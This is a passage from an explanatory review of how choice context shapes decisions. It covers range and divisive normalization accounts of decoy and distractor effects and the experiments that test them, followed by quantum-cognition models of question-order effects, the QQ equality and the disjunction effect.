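| With E (80, 20) | 40 | 40 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| With N (62, 38) | 22 | 22 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.91 + 0.09 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

With only A and B, A leads by 20 points in battery life and B leads by 20 points in speed. Each attribute has a range of 20, so each lead counts as 20/20, or 1. Adding D widens the battery range to 25. A's lead in battery life now counts as 20/25, or 0.8, while B's lead in speed still counts as 1, so B is preferred. This scaling produces the attraction effect without inhibition, loss aversion or any comparison between pairs of laptops.

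The other two effects, compromise and similarity, don't follow. E and N each stretch both ranges equally and leave a three-way tie. A curved response could produce the compromise effect. If the response were the square root of r(x), B would total 1.41 when E is on offer, and each extreme would total 1. But when N is on offer, B would total 1.25 and A would total 1, which is the reverse of the similarity effect.

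The formula also gives an odd result when options barely differ on one attribute. If B's battery rating were 59 instead of 40, A's one-point lead would span the whole battery range and count as 1. A would then tie with B, even though B is 20 points faster. The full model can reduce this effect by letting neurons adjust only partway to a new range.

### Testing the range

Range normalization fits much of the original evidence on where decoys work best. The range decoy at (60, 30) cuts A's lead to 20/30, or 0.67, a bigger cut than D makes. The frequency decoy at (50, 40) stretches neither range, so it should have no effect. Huber and colleagues' results follow this order, except that frequency decoys had a small effect.

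Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, tested this weak point by adding another decoy within the range of the existing options, so it could not widen the range on any attribute. The target's relative share still fell significantly on average, so something other than the range must affect these choices.

Soltani and colleagues tested their model on 21 male students. For each student, they estimated the prize that would make a 30% chance of winning it as attractive as a 70% chance of winning $20. The student then looked at these two gambles and a decoy for eight seconds. One of the three vanished, and the student had two seconds to choose between the other two. The researchers analyzed the trials in which the decoy vanished, so they could include decoys that were better than one of the gambles and that everyone would otherwise have chosen.

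Students were more likely to choose a gamble when a nearby decoy was worse than it, and less likely when the decoy was better. The model predicts both effects. For example, even if a laptop at (65, 45) turns out to be sold out, it still stretches the speed range to 25, so B's lead in speed shrinks to 0.8 and A wins. Students who responded strongly to one kind of decoy also tended to respond strongly to the other, which is consistent with the two effects having a common cause.

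The effect of a decoy's distance best separates the theories. In Tversky and Simonson's 1993 model, close decoys have more effect than distant ones. Under range normalization, a more distant decoy should have more effect, at least up to a point, because it stretches the scale more. In the experiment, distant decoys had a strong effect and close ones had no detectable effect. But students had only seconds to read three pairs of numbers, and some may not have noticed that a close decoy was worse.

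Soltani and colleagues also argue that the brain could compute a range with little computation. Comparing ten laptops in every possible pair on two attributes takes 90 comparisons, whereas range normalization needs only the highest and lowest value of each attribute. This counts against models in which people compare every pair of options on every attribute, but not against decision by sampling, in which people typically stop after two or three comparisons.

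Neurons that adjust to the options on the screen might also adjust to options seen a few minutes earlier, and some monkey neurons do adapt to the range of offers over about 100 trials. If earlier offers had already widened that range, adding a decoy would have little effect. Spitmaan, Horno and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* with 108 people, some of whom saw gambles with large prizes and good odds in a fifth of their trials. The decoys worked equally well with and without these gambles, so the experiment gave no sign of slow adaptation. In an unplanned analysis, one group of participants showed strong, consistent decoy effects and another did not. The researchers, who included Soltani, could explain both groups only by adding a second process, in which prize and probability compete for weight in the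 choice.

### Dividing by the total

Divisive normalization usually applies to whole options instead of attributes. If v is what each option is worth on its own, its rescaled value is

z_i = v_i / (σ + ω × (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n))

where σ is a baseline and ω sets the strength of the normalization. Webb and colleagues use a more general version that can give large values extra influence on the total.

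Every option in the set has the same denominator, and dividing their values by the same positive number cannot change their order. If A and B are worth 100 each and D is worth 90, with σ at 0 and ω at 1, then A and B each have a rescaled value of 0.5 without D and 0.34 with it. They tie in both cases. If B were slightly better than A, it would still be better after D was added. Soltani and colleagues and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of normalization cannot produce an attraction effect.

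If the mind divides each option's value by the total value of all the options, people should make more mistakes when a third option is worth more. Webb and colleagues assume that each rescaled value also has some random noise and that people choose the option with the highest result. Suppose three snacks are worth $4, $3 and 50 cents to someone. After rescaling, the gap between the best two is 1/7.5, or 0.133. If the third snack is worth $2.50, the gap shrinks to 1/9.5, or 0.105, while the noise stays the same. The person will then pick the $3 snack over the $4 one more often, even though neither has changed. The odds between two options therefore depend on a third, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

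Range normalization predicts the opposite when it is applied to whole options. The same change in the third snack narrows the range from $3.50 to $1.50, so the scaled gap between the best two grows from 0.29 to 0.67 and mistakes should become rarer. Webb and colleagues object that a value divided by the range can grow without limit when the options are close together. This is true of the version they examine, but subtracting the lowest value first, as in the formula for the laptops, keeps every result between 0 and 1.

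An efficient brain might still divide each option's value by the total. Webb and colleagues prove that if the brain has a fixed capacity for representing values, scaling them up to that limit minimizes errors, because it keeps them as far apart as the limit allows. On this view, the mistakes result from a limited supply of neurons and energy. In their experiment, the chance of choosing the best snack fell by up to 20% in the largest sets. Some of that fall would occur without normalization, since every extra option attracts a few choices by chance, but their model with divisive normalization fitted the data better than models with range normalization or none.

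Changing the formula brings back the familiar context effects. Landry and Webb (2017), in *Pairwise Normalization*, apply division to one attribute and one pair of options at a time, and derive both the attraction and compromise effects. In a simple version, a laptop rated x next to a rival rated y scores x/(x + y). When E is on offer, summing these scores over both attributes and both rivals gives B 2.10, A 2.08 and E 1.82, so B, the middle laptop, wins. When D is on offer instead, B leads A by only 2.055 to 2.053. The order can change because the denominators now differ between comparisons. But this kind of theory also assumes that the mind compares options piece by piece, which takes more computation than range normalization, whose appeal was that it needed little.

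### Scales learned from experience

The two formulas also predict different effects of the number of options on value. Bavard, Palminteri and Kahnt (2023) used this difference to compare them in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*. In eight experiments with 500 people in total, participants learned by trial and error how many points different symbols gave. In the main design, some symbols came in pairs, giving about 14 and 86 points, and others in threes, giving about 14, 50 and 86. Participants later chose between symbols from different sets.

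Under divisive normalization, the 86-point symbol should seem worth 86/100 in the pair but only 86/150 in the set of three. Under range normalization, it should seem worth 1 in both. If anything, participants in the first experiment chose top symbols from sets of three more often than top symbols from pairs, contrary to divisive normalization. They also preferred a 50-point symbol that had been the best in its set to one that had been in the middle, as range normalization predicts. But they chose 86-point symbols more often than 50-point symbols that had also been the best in their sets, so the original amounts still mattered.

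Participants chose the middle-valued symbols in a set surprisingly rarely, about as rarely as the worst ones. Bavard and colleagues therefore extend range normalization with a curve that keeps middle values low, whereas the square root that would produce a compromise effect raises them. This mismatch may not be a problem, because Spektor and colleagues report that the compromise effect reverses when people learn about gambles by trying them. A curve that keeps middle values low could help explain that reversal, although here it describes a single quantity rather than separate attributes.

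### Does a better distractor cause more mistakes?

The best-known evidence for divisive normalization in choice comes from a 2013 study by Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher, in which people chose between three snacks and monkeys chose between rewards. Summerfield and Dumbalska write in *How does value distract?* that as the worst of the three options (the distractor) became more valuable, both humans and monkeys became worse at choosing the better of the other two.

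Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, repeated the human experiment with Louie's help and a preregistered plan. Among the 102 people they analysed, the distractor's value had almost no effect on choices between the best two snacks. Its coefficient was −0.01, compared with 1.11 for the value of the best snack. In a further eye-tracking experiment with 37 people, the coefficient was −0.02, and the data were 158 times more likely if the distractor's value had no effect than if it had one.

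Gluth and colleagues also found a likely source of error in the 2013 analysis. The analysis used the distractor's value divided by the average value of the other two snacks. This ratio can be high only if the other two are not much better than the distractor, which also keeps them close to each other in value. If the distractor is worth $1, a ratio of 0.8 means the other two are worth $2.50 together and must differ by less than 50 cents, while a ratio of 0.4 means they are worth $5 together and can differ by almost $3. People make more mistakes at high ratios simply because the choice is harder. In simulations without normalization, a test based on this ratio still found a significant effect 27% of the time.

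Valuable distractors slowed people down and held their gaze for longer. Summerfield and Dumbalska suggest that captured attention may explain part of the original human result. They doubt that it explains the result in monkeys, which responded about ten times faster than the people and showed a larger effect.

A 2014 study by Bolton Chau and colleagues found that a valuable distractor makes choices more accurate. Its 21 participants chose between two bars whose colour and angle showed the size of a prize and the chance of winning it. A third bar, the distractor, appeared with them, and after a tenth of a second a coloured frame marked it as unavailable. Chau proposed that all the options excite a shared pool of neurons that holds back every response. A valuable distractor would excite this pool more, slowing the decision and giving random noise more time to average out.

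Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp gave the same task to 31 people in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) and found that valuable distractors impaired accuracy. They attributed this to attention, because people sometimes tried to choose the distractor even though it was unavailable. Chau, Law and colleagues replied in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) that both kinds of effect exist and can cancel out. In the 2014 data, in data from 44 of Gluth's participants and in a new experiment in Hong Kong, valuable distractors helped when the two available options were close in value, but helped less or did harm when the choice was easy. Chau and colleagues explain this with a model in which a normalizing process and an inhibiting process race to make the decision.

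In *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, Kohl, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two processes in the brain. Without stimulation, their 31 participants showed the same pattern, in which the distractor helped on hard choices and hurt on easy ones. Magnetic pulses over a part of the parietal cortex where earlier brain scans had found signs of normalization shifted the distractor's effect towards helping. But the shift appeared only when the distractor was on the opposite side of the screen from the stimulated hemisphere, and the key test was only just significant (p = 0.044).

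### The same effect without a distractor

The experiments with coloured bars also included trials with only two options. Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, used these trials to re-examine five datasets from the 2014 and 2018 studies, with 144 participants in total. They matched each three-option trial with trials that had the same two available options and no distractor, then tested whether the missing distractor's value predicted accuracy in the two-option trials. It did, and the apparent benefit was again larger for hard choices. The distractor cannot have caused this benefit, because participants did not see it in those trials.

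The cause was the list of trials, which was the same for every participant. The original analysis measured difficulty by expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. Cao and colleagues found that participants behaved more as if they added the two. A 90% chance of £1 beats an 80% chance of £1 by 10 pence in expected value, and a 50% chance of 50 pence beats a 30% chance of 50 pence by the same amount. But for someone who adds the probability to the prize in pounds, the difference is 0.1 in the first pair and 0.2 in the second, which makes the second choice easier. By accident, valuable distractors tended to appear with pairs that were easy for people who add.

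After this correction, the distractor's expected value no longer had an effect. When Cao and colleagues measured value by adding prize and probability, they found a modest harmful effect (p = 0.024, without correcting for the number of tests). The effect was weaker (p = 0.065) when they measured the distractor's value relative to the best option. The 2020 claim that distractors help with hard choices and harm easy ones therefore loses much of its support. The flaw could also affect the trials without stimulation in Kohl and colleagues' experiment, but it would not readily explain a difference between trials with and without magnetic pulses.

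Even the remaining harm may have little to do with dividing by a total. The distractor's position had a clearer effect than its overall value. When the distractor was close to the better option but worse than it, people chose that option more often, which is the attraction effect. When the distractor was close but better, they chose that option less often. Cao and colleagues reproduced both effects with a model in which people give less weight to a value when it ranks low on its attribute. Models with divisive normalization could not reproduce them. The attraction effect was stronger than its opposite, so poor distractors helped overall, which made valuable ones look harmful.

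### A curved code for value

In *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, Jurewicz, Sleezer and colleagues (2024) propose another reason why a third option might affect choices. They recorded 122 neurons in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating options, while two macaques searched through offers of juice. Each trial had four or seven offers, hidden behind masks. A monkey uncovered an offer by looking at it, took it by continuing to look, and rejected it by looking away.

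The neurons' firing rates can be plotted as a single point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The points for different amounts of juice lay on a curve, whereas they would have lain on a straight line if firing rose in proportion to value. Other neurons that add up these firing rates, with a fixed weight for each neuron, in effect replace the curve with a straight line. A line fits a short piece of the curve well, but adding a very poor offer makes the piece longer, so the line fits worse and good offers become harder to tell apart.

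The monkeys' choices matched this prediction. Over 44,335 trials, they took the best offer they had seen about 95% of the time, and did so more often when the worst offer they had seen was more valuable. The effect was strongest when the best offers were close in value, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the number of offers. This result is the opposite of what divisive normalization predicts and of what Louie and colleagues found in monkeys in 2013. Unlike the monkeys in the 2013 study, those in the newer study saw the offers one at a time, but nobody has shown that this difference explains the conflict.

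Range normalization predicts the same behaviour as the curved code, so the choices alone can't show which is correct. The recordings give some support to the curve, because it was already present for the first offer in a trial, before the monkey had seen any others. But the researchers did not design the task to test decoys, and they had to combine neurons they had mostly recorded at different times. The study also shows only that the curve and the mistakes occur together, because the researchers did not alter the neurons to see whether the mistakes changed.

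### When one attribute stands out

Economists have developed theories of scaling that don't refer to neurons. In relative thinking, a theory by Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein that Dean (2022), in *Choice Set Effects*, teaches alongside divisive normalization, a given difference matters less when the range of that attribute is wider. Salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer applied to shopping in 2013, starts from attention instead. Buyers give too much weight to whichever attribute of a product is most unusual for the choice set. A common form of the salience function is

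s(x) = |x − average| / (x + average)

where x is the product's value on an attribute and the average is taken over all the products on offer. A $10 difference therefore stands out more among cheap products than among expensive ones.

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a French wine at $20 and an Australian one at $10. Suppose a buyer thinks the French wine is worth $30 and the Australian one $20, so both are equally good deals. The buyer gives full weight to the attribute that stands out and half weight to the other. In the table, the shop then adds a third bottle, also worth $30 to the buyer but priced at $30. In the restaurant, both original wines cost $40 more, and the buyer has to order one.

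| Setting | What stands out in the French wine | What stands out in the Australian wine | French wine's value | Australian wine's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Price (0.14 against 0.09) | Price (0.20 against 0.11) | 15 − 20 = −5 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Shop with the $30 bottle | Quality (0.06 against 0) | Price (0.33 against 0.14) | 30 − 10 = 20 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Restaurant | Quality (0.09 against 0.04) | Quality (0.11 against 0.05) | 30 − 30 = 0 | 20 − 25 = −5 |

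In the shop, the buyer chooses the Australian wine. Adding the $30 bottle as a decoy raises the average price to $20, so the French wine's price no longer stands out and the buyer switches to it. This is an attraction effect, but salience theory does not predict one for every decoy. With laptops A and B alone, each laptop's weaker attribute stands out, and each has a value of 70. Adding decoy D makes each one's stronger attribute stand out instead, which raises both values to 80. A and B therefore remain tied, whereas range normalization predicts that B wins.

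The restaurant example distinguishes the theories better. Adding $40 to both prices leaves the price range at $10, so range normalization predicts no change, while salience theory predicts that the buyer will switch to the French wine. In a similar comparison in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, 68% of people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% said so when the calculator cost $125. The saving is the same, so a rule based only on the range of prices cannot explain the difference. Salience theory can, but so can the curve in prospect theory's value function or a rule that divides each price by the total.

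## What does quantum cognition claim, and what has it predicted?

Theories of comparison and scaling explain how one option changes the appeal of another, but not why answering one question should change the answer to the next. Physicists found in the early twentieth century that the results of two measurements on a particle can similarly depend on which comes first. Quantum theory accounts for this with its own rules of probability, and since the 1990s some psychologists have applied the same rules to judgments and choices.

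This approach is known as quantum cognition. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, describe it as the probability theory of quantum mechanics without the physics, and note that none of the current models depends on quantum processes in neurons. It differs from most classical models in how it treats uncertainty. In those models, a voter who tells a pollster that a politician is honest already held that opinion or leaned towards it. In a quantum model, the voter may have had no definite opinion until asked, and answering changes the voter's state of mind for the next question.

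### Answers as directions

In the simplest version, an arrow of length 1 on a flat page represents a person's state of mind. Each yes-or-no question has two axes at right angles, one for each answer. The arrow's projection onto the yes axis runs from the point where the axes cross to the point where a line from the arrow's tip meets the yes axis at a right angle. The probability of a yes is the squared length of this projection. If the arrow is at an angle θ to the yes axis, the probability of a yes is cos²θ and the probability of a no is sin²θ, which add up to 1. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer and still has length 1.

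Suppose the "yes to A" and "yes to B" axes are 45 degrees apart, and the arrow lies between them, 20 degrees from "yes to A" and 25 degrees from "yes to B". A person who is asked question B first says yes with probability cos² 25°, or 0.82. If question A comes first, the arrow moves to "yes to A" with probability 0.88 or to "no to A" with probability 0.12. Both of these axes are 45 degrees from "yes to B", so answering A first lowers the probability of a yes to B from 0.82 to cos² 45°, or 0.50.

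| Answers | Probability if A comes first | Probability if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| No to both | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Questions A and B are incompatible, meaning they cannot both have definite answers at once. An arrow that lies along one of A's axes is always at an angle to both of B's. If two questions are compatible, their order makes no difference and the ordinary rules of probability apply. Pothos and Busemeyer admit that nobody yet knows what makes two questions incompatible. In practice, researchers often infer incompatibility from an order effect, so the theory does not predict where such effects will occur.

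The same geometry may explain a well-known error. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who sounded like a feminist and unlike a bank teller. People judged it more likely that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be true if both judgments refer to the same set of possible Lindas. Suppose the arrow is 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and the two axes are 60 degrees apart. The direct route to "bank teller" has a probability of 0.03, while the route through "feminist" has a probability of 0.88 × 0.25, or 0.22. If incompatibility causes this error, order effects should accompany it. Pothos and Busemeyer report that a 2018 study by Yearsley and Trueblood confirmed this prediction.

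### The QQ equality

Choosing an angle to fit one result provides only weak evidence for a theory. Psychologists took quantum models seriously mainly because the models make a prediction with no adjustable parameters. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived this prediction, which they called the QQ equality, in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*. It states that the probability of giving different answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same whichever question comes first.

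A short proof needs only Pythagoras. Let a and b be the arrow's projections onto "yes to A" and "yes to B", and let Ba be the projection of a onto "yes to B". If A comes first, the route "yes to A, then no to B" ends in a − Ba, and the route "no to A, then yes to B" ends in b − Ba. The first of these lies along "no to B" and the second along "yes to B", so they are at right angles, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the difference between them:

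P(different answers) = |a − Ba|² + |b − Ba|² = |a − b|²

Starting with B gives |b − a|², which is the same number. In the worked case, a is 0.94 long, b is 0.91 long and they are 45 degrees apart, so |a − b|² is 0.50. The sums from the table, 0.44 + 0.06 and 0.09 + 0.41, are also both 0.50. The proof also holds in more than two dimensions.

Wang and Busemeyer checked the equality on a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton's share of yes answers was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% and 60%. The gap between them was 18 points when each man's question came first and 3 when it came second. Yet among people who answered yes or no to both questions, the share who said yes for one man and no for the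 other was 22.1% when Clinton came first and 22.5% when Gore did. In a 1995 poll about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap grew instead, from 21 points in first position to 31 in second, but the shares giving different answers for the two men were again almost identical, at 40.3% and 40.6%.

The largest test of the equality used 70 US national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) reports strong support for it. The equality holds automatically if question order has no effect, so surveys that show an order effect are more informative. Small samples can also miss a violation. In one of Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiments, 35% of people gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 28% did in the other, and this counted as a pass because each group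 had only about 110 people.

One of the early polls clearly violated the equality. It asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer reply that the equality applies only if nothing but the first answer changes the person's state before the second question. In this poll, the interviewer described each player's offence just before asking about him. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that each description could count as part of its question, in which case the equality should hold. Wang and Busemeyer's exception is reasonable, but the poll's results had been public since 2002, so the exception was not a forecast. Inside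 Science reports another expected failure, in a survey with a third question between the two.

A two-dimensional model with one axis for each answer is too simple for these polls. It requires the chance of a yes to B after a yes to A to equal the chance of a yes to A after a yes to B. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 92% of people who had just called Clinton honest said the same of Gore, but only 74% of those who had just called Gore honest said the same of Clinton. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) found that most models with one axis per answer fail this kind of test on existing data. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that an answer can occupy several dimensions, which removes this requirement and keeps the QQ equality. This is mathematically correct, but a model with more dimensions can also fit more patterns, so much of the case for it then depends on the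 equality. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* adds that the equality probably cannot extend beyond two questions or beyond two answers to each.

### A classical route to the same result

Wang and colleagues challenged other researchers to explain the equality without quantum rules. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposed a class of models in which people may repeat a choice. In a simple invented example, 47% of people think both Clinton and Gore are honest, 20% think neither is, 28% trust only Gore and 5% trust only Clinton. Everyone answers the first question sincerely, and a third of people then repeat that answer to the second, whatever they think. The table compares this model with the poll, excluding respondents who gave no opinion.

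| Answers | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Neither honest | 28.9% | 29.3% | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Different answers in total | 22.1% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 22.0% |

The equality holds because the only people who answer the two questions differently are those who hold different opinions of Clinton and Gore and do not repeat their first answer, and this group is the same size in both orders. The order effect arises because far more people trust only Gore than only Clinton. Some of those who trust only Gore repeat their first answer, so they say yes twice if asked about Gore first and no twice if asked about Clinton first.

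This version has four adjustable numbers, and it cannot explain the Gingrich and Dole poll, where the gap widened. A fuller classical model would need to include more than one kind of person. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) describes another classical proposal, Costello and Watts's, in which order effects come from ordinary probability plus random noise. Pothos and Busemeyer reply that inventing a model for a known result is easier than predicting the result. Their argument is a fair reason to credit the quantum model with the discovery, but it does not show that people's opinions are indefinite before anyone asks.

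### Interference and the disjunction effect

Suppose a researcher asks only about B. The arrow is the sum of its projections onto "yes to A" and "no to A", so its projection onto "yes to B" is also a sum of two pieces, one through each answer to A. Quantum rules add the pieces before squaring:

P(yes to B) = |piece through yes + piece through no|²
= P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) + Δ

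Here Δ is the interference term, which equals twice the product of the two pieces when both lie along one axis. Under the classical law of total probability, Δ is always zero. In the worked case, the pieces are 0.66 and 0.24 long. Their squares, 0.44 and 0.06, add up to 0.50, but the square of their sum is 0.82, so Δ is 0.32. If the arrow were 20 degrees to the other side of "yes to A", the pieces would point in opposite directions. The probability of a yes to B would then be 0.18 and Δ would be −0.32, although the probability of a yes to A would still be 0.88.

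Quantum theorists use this term to explain the disjunction effect, which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When players knew that their opponent had defected, 3% cooperated. When they knew that their opponent had cooperated, 16% did, and when they did not know their opponent's move, 37% did. If players who did not know the move had chosen as they would after learning it, their cooperation rate would have been between 3% and 16%.

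A positive interference term moves the prediction in the right direction, but only by a limited amount. If a player expects the opponent to defect with probability q, the two pieces have lengths √(0.03q) and √(0.16(1 − q)). Even when they point the same way, the square of their sum cannot exceed 0.03 + 0.16, or 19%, for any value of q. When q = 0.5, the limit is 16%. A model in which learning the opponent's move only projects the player's state therefore cannot reach 37%.

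Pothos and Busemeyer write that their 2009 model, built from the game's payoffs and people's wish for consistency, predicted the sign and size of the interference. To match Shafir and Tversky's exact figures, a model of this kind would need a further assumption, such as that hearing the opponent's move also changes how the player decides. Shafir and Tversky proposed that people work out the consequences of each move when they know what the opponent did, but fail to do so when they don't. This explanation is less precise, but it has no ceiling at 19%. The quantum account did lead researchers to ask whether the order in which people meet the known and unknown cases matters, and a 2020 experiment with gambles found that it does.

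### Preferences that rise and fall

The quantum prediction closest to ordinary choices between valued options is that average preference strength should go up and down over time. In most evidence accumulation models, average support for the favoured option rises and then levels off. A quantum version represents a person's preference as a wave spread along a scale from "strongly prefer left" to "strongly prefer right". Information about the options pushes the wave towards one end, where it bounces back, and the average moves with it. Making a choice partway through should also affect later ratings, because it removes the part of the wave on the rejected side.

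Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac tested both predictions in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model* (2021). In their first experiment, 105 students compared pairs of restaurant gift cards. After five seconds, one group chose a card, while the other clicked the mouse button they were told to click. Between 3 and 45 seconds later, the students rated which card they preferred and how strongly. In the second experiment, which used gambles, 62 participants sometimes chose and sometimes only clicked.

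Average preference strength, measured as distance from the middle of the rating scale, went up and down in both experiments. People did not necessarily switch from one card to the other and back. In the first experiment, the average varied by 5.3 points on a 30-point scale when people had not made a choice first, and by 3.5 points when they had. Preferences were stronger without a choice at 9 seconds, but stronger after a choice at 18 seconds.

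Kvam and colleagues conclude that choosing steadies a preference. The second experiment supports this less clearly, since the estimated averages moved by 1.07 points on a 10-point scale after a choice and only 0.56 without one. One analysis of the first experiment also fitted a curve with six coefficients to ratings at six points in time, and such a curve can pass through any six averages. The evidence for regular swings therefore depends on how precisely the experiment measured each average. However, a more flexible analysis and the second experiment, which varied the timing continuously, also found these swings.

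A mixture of a classical and a quantum random walk fitted the averages best, even after a penalty for having six parameters instead of three. The purely classical walk did not reproduce the swings or the effect of choosing, and the purely quantum walk did not reproduce the overall rise in the second experiment. On a scale from 0 (fully quantum) to 1 (fully classical), the mixing weight was 0.23 for the gift cards and 0.64 for the gambles. A classical model could produce swings if people switched their attention between attributes, but Kvam and colleagues object that it would not explain why many people switch at similar times. They also point out that an ordinary neural network could carry out the quantum part of the mixture.

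### Asking the same question again

Quantum models also have trouble with repeated questions in opinion polls. A person who says yes to A, answers B and is then asked A again will often repeat the first answer. But in the worked case, the model predicts that half of those who said yes to A will now say no, because answering B leaves the arrow 45 degrees from both of A's axes. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, showed that standard quantum models can produce either order effects or stable answers, but not both.

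*Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) tested this sequence on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reports that asking B made answers to A less certain, as the theory predicts. But some people repeated their first answer to A, and projection alone cannot explain people who do this and also show order effects. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) therefore replaced projection with a more general kind of measurement that can change the state in other ways.

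Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, explain how that model works. Everyone can start with a definite belief about A and about B. After answering one question, the first of three types of people keeps both beliefs, the second makes the other belief disagree with the answer, and the third makes it agree. These rules reproduce the QQ equality because the share of people who give different answers to A and B is the same in either order. It includes everyone of the second type, nobody of the third, and those of the first type whose two beliefs differ. If A is asked again after B, everyone repeats their first answer to it. The model uses quantum notation, but it doesn't require people to have indefinite opinions, only beliefs that can change when they answer.

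Tull and Ozawa (2026) generalise this point in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proving that a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from successive decisions if each decision can disturb the person's state of mind. Interference and order effects therefore rule out only classical models in which answering leaves that state unchanged. Supporters of quantum models can still argue that theirs are simpler and rule out more outcomes, as the QQ equality does. However, the simple projection models with this advantage cannot account for both order effects and people repeating their earlier answers.

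Tull and Ozawa suggest looking instead at decisions that people make in parallel. In physics, measurements on two separated particles can violate Bell inequalities, which means they are correlated in ways that no classical model of two separate parts allows. Pothos and Busemeyer cite several reports of similar patterns in psychology, including in how people interpret ambiguous word pairs such as "boxer bat". These tests are harder to interpret than those in physics because the same person makes both decisions, and either may influence the other.

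Some survey data fit neither the simplest classical model nor the simplest quantum one. In *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, Brody (2024) analysed an Ipsos poll of 2,158 British adults that was based on a television comedy about leading questions. In the group first asked about youth unemployment, crime and discipline, 45% favoured bringing back national service and 38% opposed it. In the group first asked about war and weapons, 34% favoured it and 48% opposed it. The last question asked one group whether they would favour national service and the other whether they would oppose it, so wording may explain part of the difference. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain with a classical model in which earlier questions leave opinions unchanged.

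The simplest quantum model fails for another reason. When each answer has a single axis, the probabilities for the second question are averages of those for the first, so the most popular answer to the second cannot have a larger share than the most popular answer to the first. But in the Ipsos poll, 52% said yes to the first question and 81% to the second. Brody describes a more elaborate quantum scheme that could fit these results, though testing its assumptions would require new data. The simplest model's failure is not very surprising, because it would fail for any divisive question followed by one that people largely agree on. Still, it is another reason to give answers more than one dimension.

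People's estimates of probability pose a harder problem for quantum models. Costello and Watts found that certain combinations of these estimates add up as classical probability requires, even when the individual estimates are biased. Their model, in which people reason classically but make random errors, predicts this result, and the quantum model does not. Pothos and Busemeyer acknowledge that quantum theorists have not yet answered this challenge.

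## Do quantum models explain decoys and framing?

Models of question order do not apply directly to decoys, because a decoy changes choices without anyone answering an earlier question. Quantum decision theory, a separate approach founded by Yukalov and Sornette, does make numerical predictions about decoys. Their 2016 paper, *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty*, starts from the double-slit experiment in physics. Particles pass through a screen with two slits and land on a detector, and they form an interference pattern only if nobody finds out which slit each one went through. In the theory, a buyer's hesitation, for instance over whether price or quality matters more, corresponds to the particle's passage through the slits, and the final choice corresponds to its arrival at the detector.

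Because nobody observes this hesitation, the probability of choosing option A includes an interference term:

p(A) = f(A) + q(A)

Here f is the utility factor, the probability that the buyer would choose A if they considered only how useful each option is. For gambles with a positive average payoff, f is usually the gamble's share of the options' total average value, as in Luce's rule. If one gamble is worth 20 francs on average and the alternative is 10 francs for certain, the gamble's utility factor is 20/30, or 0.67. The attraction factor, q, covers feelings, biases and other influences, and it adds up to zero across the options. It differs from the attraction effect because an option can have an attraction factor whether or not there is a decoy.

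In principle, q follows from the buyer's state of mind, but nobody can measure the quantities involved. Yukalov and Sornette therefore use a general estimate, the quarter law, which puts the average size of q at 0.25. With two options, the more attractive one gains 25 percentage points and the other loses 25.

### Microwave ovens, frogs and other decoys

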